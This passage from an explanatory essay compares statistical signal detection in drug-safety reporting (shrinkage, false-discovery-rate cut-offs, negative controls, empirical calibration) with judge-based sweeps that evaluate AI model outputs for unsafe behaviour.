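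Tests on known side effects may also be too easy, because doctors tend to report a reaction more often once they have heard of it. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* addresses this by dating the reactions and scoring each method only on the reports available by a given year.

### Choosing the cut-off

The threshold seems to matter more than the choice between shrinkage and a simple ratio. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises a European research project, PROTECT, which reached much the same conclusion. The project recommended choosing the statistic mainly for ease of use, and setting the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals and the resources for checking them.

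In 2009, Ismaïl Ahmed and colleagues proposed using the FDR to set the shrinker's cut-off. They calculate the probability that λ is 1 or less for each pair, then apply the same averaging rule that a sweep could use with the lfdr. With a 5% target, the pair in the table with two reports would qualify because its null probability is 4%. It fails the FDA's rule, which requires 95% confidence that λ is above 2. Ahmed's rule would flag such a pair one report sooner than the FDA's.

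In a comparison of five automated methods, it found the most real signals and found them soonest. With a 5% target, it flagged 87% of the reference signals that had more than three reports, an average of 15.8 months before a drug-safety committee investigated them. This suggests that the shrinker's delays in the ten-pair test came largely from its strict cut-off, although the two tests used different signals.

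Some drug-safety researchers accept far more false alarms than geneticists do. Cavadino and colleagues (2018) searched 28,765 combinations of medications and birth defects and found that an FDR target of 50% gave a reasonable workload. A single FDR analysis identified eight medications, three of them known to be high-risk. A version that grouped related medications identified 16, six of them high-risk.

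*Bayesian hierarchical methods in the detection of potentially teratogenic first-trimester medications* then compared the grouped FDR method with hierarchical models. One hierarchical model found 23% of the high-risk medications, compared with 14% for the grouped FDR method, but it produced 71 signals to check instead of 16. If 14% corresponds to the six medications found earlier, the model found about four more for 55 more checks. The hierarchical models did no better than the grouped FDR method when they produced a similar number of signals to check.

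### Errors that shrinkage doesn't remove

In the supplement data, the pair with the second-highest lower limit is an eye vitamin and a form of macular degeneration, with 13 reports against 0.6 expected. People take this vitamin because they have macular degeneration, so the association is real but the vitamin probably didn't cause the disease. Shrinkage corrects for chance but not for this kind of bias, and more reports would make the association look stronger.

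One remedy is to use negative controls, which are pairs of a treatment and an outcome that researchers are confident have no causal link. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown nails in a comparison of two drugs that prevent blood clots. If a study design repeatedly produces apparent effects on such outcomes, it is biased.

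OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of p-values*, from a research network that develops software for health data, explains how to use the controls. The analyst estimates the effect for each control and fits a distribution to the systematic errors. A calibrated p-value then allows for both systematic and random error. If the systematic errors have mean b and standard deviation s, an estimate y with standard error e has the test score

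z = (y − b) / √(s² + e²).

Suppose a drug appears to raise a risk by 65%, which is 0.50 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.15. The ordinary p-value is 0.0009. If the errors on the controls average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30, accounting for them lowers z from 3.3 to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 0.37. Even with unlimited data the p-value would be 0.32, because a larger sample reduces the standard error of the drug's estimate but not the standard deviation of the controls' errors.

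In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan, DuMouchel and colleagues (2014) found evidence that most observational studies would report a significant effect when none existed. Calibration brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5%. When they applied it to published results with p-values below 0.05, at least 54% were no longer significant. That estimate assumes that the published studies had biases like those the researchers measured.

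### How far the comparison applies to a sweep

In a sweep, control prompts serve as negative controls. One advantage the evaluator has over a drug regulator is knowing the exposure. Drug reports don't record how many people took a drug without trouble, so regulators derive the expected count from reports on other drugs. If one drug produces a large share of the reports of some event, it raises the expected count for all the others and can hide their effects. An evaluator knows that each site had 50 outputs and can multiply 50 by a separately measured judge error rate to get the expected count.

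If an evaluator used the overall flag rate, as the regulators do, the expected count in the worked example would be 0.119 instead of 0.1, which does little harm. But in a category where half the sites were unsafe, the expected count would be 1.05. Three flags would then look like about three times the expected count, even though they are 30 times what a null site would produce.

An evaluator can also resample a suspicious site. A regulator with one suspicious report has to wait for more patients to be harmed, so a strict cut-off can delay a warning by months or years. Shrinkage does much less harm in a sweep, as long as the evaluator uses it to decide which sites to resample first and doesn't treat a low score as proof that a site is safe.

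Errors in a sweep may be harder to notice, though, because a sweep usually relies on one judge, while drug reports come from many people. Drug reports can still share errors, as paraphrased prompts do, because several reports can describe the same case. When researchers removed duplicates and tidied drug names in FDA reports from 2004 to 2009, the number of reports fell from 2.23 million to 1.64 million.

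Drug reports can also reveal harms that nobody was looking for, because patients and doctors describe whatever they notice. A sweep covers only the prompts someone chose and counts only the behaviours the judge was told to flag. If a model has some other problem, the sweep will not count it, and neither shrinkage nor more sampling will reveal it.
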